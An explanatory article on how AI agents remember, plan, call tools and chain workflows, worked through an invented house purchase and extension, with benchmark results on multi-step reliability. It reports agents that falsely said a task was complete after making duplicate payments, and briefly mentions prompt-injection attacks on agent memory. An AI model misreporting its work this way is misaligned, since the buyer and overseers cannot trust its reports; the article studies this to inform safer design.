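Some facts go out of date without anyone saying so. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and months later mentions a broken leg. The second message does not mention cycling, but the assistant should infer from it that a cycle route is no longer a good suggestion. Similarly, a buyer may ask in March for a short drive to her office and mention in May that her new job is fully remote. The agent should then give the commute much less weight in its search.

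Chao and colleagues wrote 400 such cases and hid them in long chat histories. They asked directly whether the old fact still held, asked questions that wrongly assumed it did, and asked for help with something that depended on the change. The best of the models they tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2 percent right, though newer models may do better. Systems often retrieved the new information but failed to act on it, so better search alone would not solve the problem.

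Better search may even retrieve the old fact more reliably, since a stale memory can match the question closely, as *PACMI* points out. The paper proposes recording which memories depend on which others. If the buyer's mortgage rate changes, the program could then flag the estimated monthly payment and every shortlist based on it for review.

Keeping the old values can also lead to wrong answers. When Spencer stored each version of a fact as a separate entry, the answering model received the outdated values too and got 72 of 81 questions right. It got 79 right when the history was written as ordinary prose.

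### False memories and wrong guesses about the buyer

An agent can also remember things that never happened. In *Generative Agents*, the characters rarely made up whole events, but they did embellish real ones. One character, who knew that a neighbour was running for mayor, added that the neighbour would make an announcement the next day, though the two had never discussed it. *HaluMem* (2025) tests separately for errors in extracting memories, updating them and using them to answer questions.

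Repeated summarising can have a similar effect. "The seller might consider $430,000" becomes "the seller would consider $430,000" and then "the seller will accept $430,000". The agent then bases its next offer on a promise the seller never made. To prevent this, each summary should link to the original message, and the agent should reread that message before it acts on anything important.

You can't tell from an agent's tone whether its memory is true. The most accurate system in Spencer's tests declined to answer in only 8 of 972 responses. When it was wrong, it gave a specific false answer 93.9 percent of the time.

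Storing what other people say as claims, with their source, also helps. An agent that remembers "the seller's broker says the roof is new" may pay for a roof inspection that it would skip if it remembered only "the roof is new." In Spencer's tests, a network that stored claims this way did not repeat a planted falsehood as fact in any of 42 trials, while some systems that dropped the source did. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker using prompt injection could keep adapting them.

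Preferences are easier to get wrong than events, because the agent often has to guess them. MemoryBank uses a model to infer the user's personality from conversations, then condenses the daily results into a general portrait. In *Generative Agents*, a character called Isabella rarely refused other characters' repeated suggestions for a party, which included a Shakespeare reading, and later said she was very interested in literature.

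The buyer's agent could make the same kind of mistake. If she asks several questions about a house's swimming pool because she is worried about her toddler, the agent may store "wants a pool" and rank houses with pools higher. She then sees more pools and asks more questions about them, which seems to confirm the guess. The agent should mark the note as a guess, keep the questions that led to it, and check it with her before using it in the search.

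### Three ways to learn

**Written lessons.** In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent attempts a task and an evaluator judges the result. If the attempt failed, a model writes a short account of what went wrong, which the agent has in its context window on the next try. The researchers tested this on 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, such as finding a spatula hidden in a drawer. With up to 12 rounds of attempts, the agent completed 130 of them, while an agent that retried without written lessons stopped improving after about six rounds.

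The method works only if the agent can restart the task after a failure. The simulation put the spatula back each time, but a house seller will remember an insulting first offer. The method also needs a reliable evaluator. The agent in this experiment kept only its last three lessons, and *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) still uses that limit. A house purchase would produce far more lessons, so the agent would need to store them like other memories and retrieve the right ones.

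Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft by writing short programs. When a program works, the agent saves it in a library with a description, then reuses it for similar tasks or builds it into larger programs. A separate call to GPT-4 acts as a critic and decides whether the task is complete. According to *VoyagerVision* (2025), a later project based on Voyager, the critic checks for practical failures, such as too little iron for a sword, and for mistakes, such as trying to make an item that does not exist in the game.

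In a new Minecraft world, Voyager succeeded in all 12 trials of four unfamiliar tasks. Without its library, it succeeded in 11 of 12 but generally needed about one and a half to two times as many rounds, so the library mostly saved time here. The house-buying agent could likewise save a working routine for checking an address on the flood map, once a person has tested it on addresses whose flood zones are already known.

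**Further training.** A developer can also train the model's weights on examples of good work or on feedback about results. Sumers and colleagues say this costs more than storing text. It also risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. Wang and colleagues argue that a library of programs eases this problem, since adding a program leaves the weights unchanged. A note or program is also much easier to inspect and delete than something the model learned in training, which is a strong reason to keep one buyer's finances out of the weights.

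### What a single purchase can teach

House purchases are too rare for the agent to learn much about them from one buyer, but each purchase includes many smaller tasks that repeat. The agent may assess a hundred listings, arrange fifteen viewings and make four offers, so it can learn what this buyer dislikes and how long this lender takes to reply. During the extension, it can learn that the permit website rejects large files.

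The agent should be slow to generalise from such experiences. Dou and colleagues note that repeated failures after a website has changed show that a procedure is out of date, but a single failed action does not. Most lessons from a house purchase rest on one or two cases. If a seller rejects an offer 5 percent below the asking price, the agent learns something about that seller but very little about how the next seller would respond.

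A company could pool its buyers' experience, and there is some evidence that what one agent has learned can help another. Another agent, AutoGPT, failed all 12 trials of the unfamiliar Minecraft tasks on its own but completed four when Wang and colleagues gave it Voyager's library. But both agents were playing the same game under the same rules, and house purchases vary much more.

Pooling would also put buyers' privacy at risk. A lesson such as "buyers with this budget usually raise their offer when they hear of a rival" would help any seller, and the company might serve sellers too. Removing names offers limited protection because deeds are generally public in the United States, so a note about a purchase on Mill Lane in May may be enough to identify the buyer.

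Errors would spread as well. Suppose a shared routine misreads flood tables that run over a page break, and this affects one house in fifty. If 5,000 buyers each have one house checked, 100 of them would get wrong results. Pooling also makes the mistake easier to find, and once somebody notices it, the company can correct it for everyone at once.

The company would learn within weeks whether a sale closed, but only much later, if ever, whether the buyer overpaid or the house had hidden defects. An agent that learns from pooled results could become very good at closing sales without getting any better at choosing houses. Procedures that people can test against public records, such as the flood lookup, are the safest to share. The buyer's finances, preferences and negotiations should stay in her own store.

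## How does it plan, act and chain steps into a workflow?

Buying the house and building the extension will take hundreds of tool calls. Some have to happen in a fixed order, others can run at the same time, and each payment must be made exactly once.

### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a seller has accepted the invented buyer's offer of $432,000 for 31 Ash Street. The contract gives her until April 20 to withdraw because of the building's condition, so the agent has to find a surveyor, the inspector who carries out the survey. Its first tool call has five stages:

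1. **Description.** The program tells the model what tools it has. One entry reads: "request_survey: emails a surveyor to ask for an appointment. Needs the address and the earliest and latest dates. Does not book or pay."
2. **Request.** The model writes the tool's name and the details in a fixed format:

```
{"name": "request_survey",
 "arguments": {"address": "31 Ash Street",
               "earliest": "April 13", "latest": "April 17"}}
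```

3. **Check.** The program confirms that the tool exists, that the dates are valid, that the address matches the contract and that the agent may contact this surveyor. If a check fails, the model gets an error message and can correct the request.
4. **Execution.** Ordinary code sends the email.
5. **Result.** The program adds "Email sent, no reply yet" to the context window.

If the tool returned only "Success", the model might take that as a booking, and the buyer could reach April 20 without a survey.

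Small changes to a tool can prevent a whole type of mistake. Anthropic found that one of its coding agents kept getting file locations wrong when it gave them relative to the current folder. The developers changed the tool to accept only full locations, and the errors stopped. The survey tool could likewise accept only the property number in the signed contract, so the model could not send the surveyor to an Ash Street in the next town.

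### A short ReAct trace

In ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, the model writes a thought before each action and reads an observation after it. The search for a survey date might go like this:

| Round | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The contract allows withdrawal until April 20, so the survey must come first. | Ask the surveyor for a date from April 13 to 17. | Two days later, the surveyor offers April 17 or April 22. |
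| 2 | April 22 is too late. The surveyor needs access on April 17. | Ask the seller's broker to open the house that morning. | The broker agrees. |
| 3 | Everyone can make April 17. | Accept the appointment. | The surveyor confirms and promises the report by April 19. |

Each choice is reasonable, but because the agent considered only its next action each time, the buyer has only one day to read the report, get a price for any repairs and decide whether to withdraw.

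*ReAct* (2022) tested the method on answering questions and checking facts with access to Wikipedia. The method did better than acting without written thoughts and about as well as reasoning without looking anything up. Combining the method with reasoning alone did best. But *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that alternating thought and action explains ReAct's success at planning. In simulated household tasks, the gains came mainly from worked examples that closely resembled the task, and even replacing words with synonyms could worsen the results. Both papers tested models that are now old, but the criticism still matters for a house purchase, which may look little like any example the developer has supplied.

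### Making and revising plans

The agent could have avoided the tight deadline by writing a plan first and working backwards from April 20. If the buyer needs four days to decide, the report must arrive by April 16, and the survey has to take place by about April 14. The agent would then have asked a second surveyor as soon as the first offered April 17.

Splitting a job into smaller goals in advance helps some models but not others. *WybeCoder* (2026) tested this approach on programs that had to come with a proof of correctness, comparing it with a single agent working straight through. Splitting the work gave clearly better results with Gemini 3, but worse results with Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.

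Another method is to search over alternatives. The model drafts several plans, predicts where each would lead, scores them and keeps the best. A coding agent can try each plan on a copy of the software and run tests. The house-buying agent can't try several offers on the same seller and keep the one that works, so it has to predict how the seller would respond to each and compare the predictions.

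Whatever the method, the plan will need revising, and how much depends on what went wrong:

- If the surveyor's website is down, the agent waits and tries again.
- If the tool rejects a date, the agent corrects the request.
- If the surveyor is fully booked, the agent keeps the goal and looks for another surveyor.
- If the survey finds a failing foundation, the goal itself is in doubt and the buyer has to decide.
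- If a payment request gets no reply, the agent must not simply send it again.

The program should also limit the number of attempts. Otherwise the agent might keep rewriting its plan while the contract's deadline passes.

### Reaching tools and other agents

Without a common standard, a developer would have to write a separate connection for every calendar, lender and map service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) started as a practical way to connect AI applications to tools, data and services (AAIF, *MCP Is Growing Up*, 2026). A provider describes its tools once, and any program that supports MCP can call them.

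The July version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) makes each request self-contained, so any of a provider's servers can answer it. If the provider must track something between calls, such as a mortgage application, it gives the model a reference number to send back each time. A tool can also request a confirmation or a missing detail before it continues. An extension called Tasks lets a program start a long job and check on it later.

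The project reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. That shows wide use by developers, but not that a given title company or permit office has connected its systems. Separate standards, such as Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, cover messages between agents. A builder's agent could use Agent2Agent to publish a description of what it does and receive a request for a quote, though neither standard can establish that the quote is honest.

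### The main workflow patterns

Anthropic's guide describes five common ways to combine model calls. Each has a use in the house purchase and a typical way of failing.

| Pattern | How it works | Use in the house purchase | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chain | Each step uses the last one's output | Extract the loan terms, compare them with the contract, draft questions for the lender | Later steps build on an early mistake |
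| Routing | A model sorts each input and sends it to the right process | Separate messages from the lender, the seller's broker and advertisers | An urgent notice ends up with the advertisements |
| Parallel work | Several calls run at once, on different parts or on the same question | Look up flood risk, taxes and recent sales together | Every call makes the same mistake, or the parts do not fit together |
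| Coordinator with sub-agents | One model decides on the subtasks, assigns them and combines the results | Investigate a house with a private well and a shared driveway | The coordinator leaves a condition out of its instructions |
| Maker with checker | One model drafts and another criticises, in a loop | Check a draft offer against the buyer's limits | The checker looks at the form and misses the substance |

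*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting experiment in which the fixed chain failed. The later stages never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, and the chain still produced a confident probability. In another case, agents criticised each other's forecasts until the agent that had been right abandoned its forecast. These are single cases, so they don't show how common the failures are.

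Code between the steps can catch some of these mistakes. After the model extracts the loan terms, for example, a program can check that the loan and the down payment add up to $432,000. It can also require several readings of a scanned contract to agree on whether the garage is included. Requiring agreement protects against random slips, but not against a page missing from the scan.

A checker needs a specific test. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that wrote a chess program. The checking agent checked whether the code would compile but not whether the program followed the rules of chess. Similarly, a checker that only judges whether an offer "looks complete" could approve one that lacks the mortgage condition.

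### The purchase and the extension as a graph

Developers often represent a long workflow as a graph, in which each step is a point and an arrow leads to every step that depends on it. In words, the two jobs could look like this:

| Step | Can start when | What the program saves | Stop and ask the buyer if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | The flood lookup has passed and the buyer approves the price | Price, conditions, expiry time | The seller wants more than $450,000 |
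| Survey | The seller has accepted | Report, April 20 deadline | It finds a serious defect |
| Title check | The seller has accepted | Title report | Someone else has a claim |
| Mortgage | The seller has accepted | Application number, terms, May 8 deadline | The lender refuses or changes the terms |
| Closing | The three steps above are complete and the buyer has had the final loan figures for three business days | Signed documents, payment record | Any figure or bank detail has changed |
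| Drawings | The buyer owns the house | Dated plans | The design will not fit the $90,000 budget |
| Quotes | The drawings are ready | Quotes, expiry dates | Every quote is over budget |
| Permit | The drawings are ready | Application number, deadlines | The office refuses or requires costly changes |
| Building contract | The buyer has chosen a quote and has the permit | Contract, payment schedule | The terms differ from the quote |
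| Each stage of work | The previous stage has passed inspection | Inspection result, payment record | The work fails or the builder asks for more money |
| Final payment | The last inspection has passed and the builder has fixed the listed defects | Receipts, warranties | A defect remains |

US federal rules require a three-day wait before closing for most mortgages. Other waits, such as the permit office's review, have no certain end date.

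The survey, title check and mortgage can happen at the same time, as can the quotes and the permit. Most of the rest has to happen in order, so if the permit takes six weeks longer than expected, a faster agent can't make up the delay. The quotes might expire while the buyer waits.

After every step, the program should save a checkpoint that lists which steps are complete, which are waiting and for whom. Code should update this record rather than the model, which might describe a step as finished when it has only sent an email. The record can still be wrong. If the program crashes after sending an offer but before updating the checkpoint, the offer will still be listed as unsent, so the program should check the sent mail when it restarts, before it acts.

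The whole job ends when the extension is finished and paid for, when the buyer cancels, or when the work reaches a limit on money or time that only she can raise.

### If the lender withdraws

Suppose the lender emails on May 4 to withdraw its approval of the loan. The buyer has already paid a $9,000 deposit, and her contract lets her cancel and recover it if she gives written notice by May 8 that she can't get a mortgage. The workflow has to do several things quickly:

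1. **Confirm the news.** The email could be forged, so the agent checks the lender's website or has someone call a number already on file.
2. **Block the steps that depend on the loan.** The program changes the mortgage from "approved" to "withdrawn" and prevents the closing and any payment towards it. The survey and title reports are still valid.
3. **Tell the buyer.** She needs to know the lender's reason, the May 8 deadline and the amount at risk.
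4. **Work on the alternatives.** The agent can approach other lenders and ask the seller for a later deadline. It should treat the extension as agreed only when both sides have signed it.
5. **Prepare to cancel.** The agent drafts the notice by May 6. If the buyer decides to withdraw, the notice has to reach the seller in the way the contract requires, and the program saves proof of delivery.
6. **Undo what it can.** It cancels the movers and asks for the deposit back. The survey fee is gone.

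An agent could make good progress with a new lender and still lose the deposit by letting May 8 pass. The deadline should therefore have its own timer in code, which keeps alerting the buyer until she chooses to extend, cancel or take the risk. If the contract had no mortgage condition, or she had given it up to make her offer more attractive, the seller might be entitled to keep the $9,000.

### Why a repeated payment request must not pay twice

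In October the builder finishes the foundations, and the agent sends an $18,000 stage payment, but the connection times out. The request may never have arrived, the payment may have gone through but the confirmation was lost, or the bank may still be processing it. The agent sees the same error message in all three cases. If it retries and the first payment also goes through, the builder receives $36,000.

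Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that an agent can't always avoid paying twice by checking the account and retrying only if the payment is missing. Suppose the first request has either been lost or will go through in two hours. Until then, the account looks the same in both cases. An agent that would pay again after an hour if the request were lost will therefore also do so if it is only delayed, and pay twice. Waiting is safe only if the agent knows the longest possible delay.

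Li also tested nine models in 25,930 trials with simulated billing, email and similar services. In part of the study, four models first used the services' usual tools and then tools that always accepted an *idempotency key*, a label that marks repeated requests as the same action.

| What went wrong | Duplicates with the usual tools | Duplicates with keys available |
|---|---|---|
| The action succeeded but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
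| The request was still in progress | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

Better models helped with lost replies, since the strongest ones almost always checked before retrying. They helped much less in the other two cases. When the delay could be up to two hours, agents that had to wait an hour before checking still made duplicates in 16 percent of trials. Agents made fewer duplicates when they had no way to look up the result, because they usually asked a human operator instead. In 90 percent of the trials with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so the buyer could not rely on its report to find the second payment.

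A payment service can recognise a repeated request by its key. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that the company saves the result of the first request made with each key and returns that result whenever a later request uses the same key. If the first $18,000 payment succeeded, the second request gets the original confirmation and no more money moves. Stripe also returns saved errors, so after confirming that the first attempt failed, the program needs a new key to try again.

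When Li's tests used keys, the remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first request or changed it when they retried. The program should therefore create the key and attach it automatically.

The program also has to choose a key that lasts long enough. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds the key from the agent's identity, the action's type and details, and a block of time, so a retry in a later block would get a different key. The system in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) keeps keys for 24 hours by default. Either works for a retry after a few seconds, but the house-buying agent might stop on Friday evening and start again on Monday. A key such as "Ash Street extension, foundation payment", saved before the first attempt, would still be the same on Monday. If the bank doesn't accept keys or may have deleted this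 one, the program should hold the payment until someone confirms with the bank what happened to the first attempt.

### Are several agents better than one?

A property purchase could be split among several AI agents, with one handling the mortgage, another the survey and a third the negotiation. Cemri and colleagues examined seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks, with six experts annotating what went wrong. They found 14 types of failure, which they grouped into poor system design, poor coordination between agents, and weak checking of results. Failure rates ranged from 41 to 86.7 percent, but the systems ran on older models such as GPT-4o. The failures are also weak evidence about whether a single agent would have done better.

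*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison in 260 set-ups with the same tools, instructions and step limits. On financial analysis, a coordinator with sub-agents raised the average score from 34.9 to 63.1 percent, because the agents could research different parts of a company at the same time. On planning tasks in Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, every type of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent. In one of those tasks, a single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and made the item, while a team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

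Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked independently and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, but the share of tasks that teams got wrong was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

Teams also use more computing, which could improve the results without any teamwork. To account for this, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies. In one, a single answer was right 67.0 percent of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5 percent, but a majority vote on the five agents' answers before the debate was right 74.7 percent of the time. Across the studies, teams scored on average 4.2 points lower than single-agent methods that could also draw several answers or use a comparable budget.

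Discussion can lower accuracy because it changes right answers as well as wrong ones. Let *p* be the share of agents that start with the right answer, *a* the chance that a round of discussion corrects a wrong answer, and *b* the chance that it spoils a right one. In *PACE*'s simplified model, the share of right answers changes in one round by

(1 − p)a − pb

This is negative whenever p is greater than a/(a + b). If discussion corrects 30 percent of wrong answers and spoils 10 percent of right ones, the threshold is 75 percent. A group that starts at 80 percent falls to 78 percent after one round. Real agents also respond to how many others disagree with them, which the formula leaves out.

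Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that if every agent reads the same documents, their messages cannot add information about the answer, though discussion can still help them use what they have. Teams can contribute more when each agent reads something different, but then the agents have to pass on the right facts. In a test with one openly available model, where each agent held part of the evidence, the debating team scored worse than random guessing among the four options.

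Other recent comparisons mostly favour a single agent or find no difference:

- Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave both sides the same amount of text for reasoning, and single agents matched or beat the teams. They expect teams to catch up when a single agent makes poor use of a long context.
- In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with a planner, an executor and a critic only tied with a single agent, at 73.9 percent, even with two to three times the computing.

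For the house purchase, this supports using sub-agents to research separate questions, such as the well, the driveway and local building costs, and a single agent to manage the steps from offer to closing. Separate agents can also help with privacy, because a sub-agent that writes to the seller's broker cannot reveal the buyer's maximum price if the program never gives it that number.

Teams of agents make mistakes harder to trace, however. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that failed runs often finish without any error message, and that models asked to judge the cause can disagree. The buyer's program should therefore record what each sub-agent received and returned.

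### Fixed workflows or the model's choice

Sixteen of the 20 case studies in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) used structured workflows, in which the agent follows a set sequence of steps. In one, the agent always looks up a patient's insurance coverage, reviews whether the treatment is necessary, and then identifies risks, but it decides how to carry out each step. In the accompanying survey, 68 percent of deployed agents took fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene.

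Developers said they chose fixed workflows for control and reliability. They can test each path in advance, guarantee that the title check comes before the payment, and find the step where something went wrong. The figures show what companies were willing to use in 2025, but they do not compare fixed workflows with freer agents on the same jobs.

The main argument for letting the model choose the next step is that nobody can write a branch for every event. A seller might die before closing, or a survey might reveal that the neighbour's garage stands partly on the property. A fixed workflow could only stop and alert a person, while an agent could read the survey, find the boundary in the county records and draft questions for a lawyer. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* emphasises that agents can adapt to intermediate results and recover from errors. Fixed workflows also need upkeep,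 since one written for closings in Florida may have the wrong steps for New York.

A single step can use both the model and fixed code. When the lender withdraws, the model is better suited to deciding which other lenders to approach and how to explain the buyer's situation. Fixed code should count down to May 8 and block the closing payment until a new loan is in place.

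## How reliably do AI agents finish tasks of many steps?

Thirty steps, a small part of the invented buyer's two jobs, are enough to show why long tasks are hard. If every step has to succeed, and a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, then an agent that completes each step with probability p will finish all n steps with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
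|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.65% | 97% | 90% | 70% |

An agent that gets 99 percent of its steps right would fail about one 30-step job in four. To finish 90 percent of such jobs, it could make only about one mistake in every 285 steps.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, calls this the textbook picture. That picture assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake and that mistakes occur independently, but neither assumption holds for real agents.

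### Repairs and spreading mistakes

Let r be the share of mistakes that the agent notices and repairs before they do harm. The failure rate per step then falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). An agent that gets 95 percent of its steps right and repairs four out of five mistakes finishes a 30-step task 74 percent of the time, the same as an agent that gets 99 percent right and repairs nothing.

Agents can most easily repair a mistake that produces an error message, as when the survey tool rejects an impossible date. The mixed-up flood table for Mill Lane produced no error message. The agent also has to notice the mistake in time, because it can't take back an offer that the seller has accepted. Agents in the OSWorld 2.0 computer tests put little effort into repairing their mistakes.

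Mistakes also cluster in certain runs. Suppose an agent gets each of 30 steps right 99 percent of the time and never corrects a mistake. If all its mistakes fall in the same 1 percent of runs, the other 99 percent succeed. If no run contains more than one mistake, the 1 percent risks at each step add up to 30 percent, and only 70 percent of runs succeed. A buyer can't work out from a per-step score where in that range her agent falls.

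One early misunderstanding can produce a cluster of errors. Suppose the buyer means her $450,000 budget to include closing costs, but the agent applies it to the price alone. The shortlist, offer and mortgage application all follow correctly from that reading, and the total with closing costs comes to $462,000. A checker that only compares each step with the previous one would not catch the mistake.

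An agent's mistakes can also lead it to make new ones, because they stay in its context window and it keeps reasoning from them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning. Based on a reading of failed runs on three tests, the paper estimates that something similar occurred in about 20 percent of failures on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, 33 percent in a simulated web shop and 48 percent in simulated household tasks. It acknowledges that judging whether a single step was correct is subjective on such tasks.

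*The Horizon Gap* treats goal drift, in which an agent gradually moves away from its original goal, as a separate problem from falling accuracy. An agent that has drifted may still carry out every step competently. One cause of drift is the compression of old material in the context window, much as the buyer's flood rule could drop out of her agent's prompt.

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps therefore shows how the risk of failure can grow over a long task, but it doesn't reliably predict how often a particular agent will finish. Measuring that requires running whole tasks several times each and counting how many runs the agent completes.

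### Success every time and success at least once

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, a measure of how often an agent completes the same task in all of k attempts. In its simulated customer service tasks, a language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a company's policies and use its tools. A program then checks whether the company's database ends up in the correct state. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded on fewer than half the tasks, and it completed fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks in all of eight attempts.

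If an agent completes task t with probability pₜ, and attempts are independent, then:

- pass^k is the average of pₜᵏ over all tasks, the share it completes in *all* of k attempts.
- pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − pₜ)ᵏ, the share it completes in *at least one* of k attempts.

Pass^k and pass@k both equal the ordinary success rate when k is 1, but pass^k falls and pass@k rises as k grows. An agent that always succeeds at half its tasks and succeeds at the other half 60 percent of the time has a pass^1 of 80 percent. Over five attempts, the easy half contributes 50 percentage points and the hard half contributes 0.5 × 0.6⁵, or about 4 points, so pass^5 is about 54 percent. Because the failures all come from the same tasks, this is higher than the 33 percent given by raising the average success rate to the fifth power (0.8⁵). The agent's pass@5 is over 99 percent.

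The right measure depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded. When an agent drafts letters to the lender, someone can pick out a good one and discard the rest, so pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, fairly describes how useful the agent is. Pass@5 is not suitable for stage payments to the builder, because a correct payment one month doesn't make up for a wrong one the next.

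### CFAgentBench and the builder's paperwork

*CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026) is the closest published test to the buyer's building job. It simulates a construction company's finance department with 35 mock applications for accounting, project management, payroll, documents, email and banking. Srivastava wrote 1,014 task descriptions, nearly 600 of them based on discussions in an online forum for construction finance staff. The main results cover 40 tasks with working graders. He checked each grader by confirming that a known correct sequence of actions passed.

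In one task, a subcontractor's insurance certificate has expired, and the agent must put that company's payments on hold and change nothing else. In another, it drafts the builder's request for a stage payment, working out the value of the latest work and the 10 percent that the customer holds back until the end. A program compares the records before and after the run. To pass, the agent must make every required change and no forbidden ones, so it can enter an invoice correctly and still fail by also approving it.

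Twenty-six of the 40 tasks include a guarded step, such as a payment, a payroll release or an official filing, which the agent must prepare and leave for a person to approve. An agent that starts the payment itself fails the task, even if the amount and recipient are correct. Srivastava bases the rule on a standard accounting control, which requires different people to prepare and approve a payment, and argues that better software doesn't remove the need for it.

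He tested three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, five times on each task. The 600 runs cost $5.14. Each cell below gives pass^1, then pass^5, in percent.

| Kind of work | Tasks | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating cost forecasts | 8 | 78 / 25 | 7 / 0 | 38 / 0 |
| Drafting payment requests to the customer | 6 | 37 / 0 | 90 / 67 | 87 / 50 |
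| Entering invoices and placing payment holds | 6 | 43 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| Checking payroll forms | 6 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Recording unbilled work at month-end | 6 | 97 / 83 | 80 / 17 | 100 / 100 |
| Resolving suspect checks | 1 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Preparing tax forms | 1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Copying approved invoices between systems | 6 | 30 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
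| **All tasks** | **40** | **67 / 38** | **45 / 30** | **54 / 40** |

DeepSeek had the highest success rate on a single attempt, but its rate fell by 43 percent when it had to succeed repeatedly, because it gave mixed results on 22 of the 40 tasks. It completed 15 every time and failed three every time. Qwen2.5 completed 16 every time, failed 14 every time and gave mixed results on ten. A company using Qwen2.5 could therefore learn fairly quickly which tasks not to give it. One successful demonstration by DeepSeek would be weak evidence that it could do a task reliably, because it completed 37 of the tasks at least once but only 15 every time.

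These scores also show that multiplying averages is misleading. DeepSeek's 67 percent raised to the fifth power is about 14 percent, but its actual score was 38 percent, higher because its successes were concentrated on certain tasks.

The models ran at temperature zero, meaning they always chose the most probable token, so repeated runs should in principle have given identical answers. Srivastava attributes the variation to the shared servers, where small differences in how calculations are grouped and rounded can change a token and, with it, a tool call. The buyer would probably rely on a shared service too.

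Srivastava's report that no model executed a forbidden payment is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the simulated payment tools never execute anything and he doesn't report how often models called them. The instructions also told the models in capital letters never to move money and warned that doing so would fail the task.

With only 40 tasks, the 95 percent interval for DeepSeek's pass^5 runs from 24 to 53 percent, so the ranking of the three models could be due to chance. The 40 tasks are variations on nine basic ones, and two kinds of work have a single task each. The drop from one attempt to five is better supported, because each model is compared with itself on the same tasks.

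Scores on the test also depended on how the agent called its tools. In an earlier version, every call had to go through one general command, and a model that tried to call the tools by their own names scored near zero. Srivastava then gave each tool its own command.

The biggest gap is that he tested no leading closed model, and he acknowledges that one might pass every task. Srivastava's *How Reliable Are AI Agents at Construction Finance Work?* (2026), an article for finance staff, is less careful. It introduces the results as a test on 1,014 tasks and states that no current agent can reliably do work across several systems.

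More recently, OpenAI tested its closed model GPT-6.2 Astra on AA-AnalystAgent, which involves finding and calculating figures from real spreadsheets and reports. The model answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK. The score can't be compared with DeepSeek's 38 percent because the questions are different, but it suggests that even a leading model can't yet repeat its work reliably on demanding financial documents.

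### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's *50 percent time horizon* is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success, and the *80 percent time horizon* is defined the same way.

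The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In May 2026, METR estimated the 50 percent horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but its 80 percent horizon at only 3 hours 6 minutes.

For a house purchase, even an 80 percent success rate is too low. Taking the 16 hours at face value gives b ≈ 0.84, which would put the 95 percent horizon at about 29 minutes and the 99 percent horizon at about four minutes. These figures are only illustrations. METR publishes no 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR also warns that its May set of tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

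Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is another reason for caution about the two short horizons above, which depend on the part of the curve that fits worst.

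Even the 50 percent figures are imprecise. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 as about 4.9 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

A time horizon is not the length of time an agent can work unsupervised, though people often read it that way. METR also wouldn't count a four-month purchase as a four-month task, because much of that time is waiting and much of the work consists of separate pieces. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times.

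### Why software tasks may not predict property work

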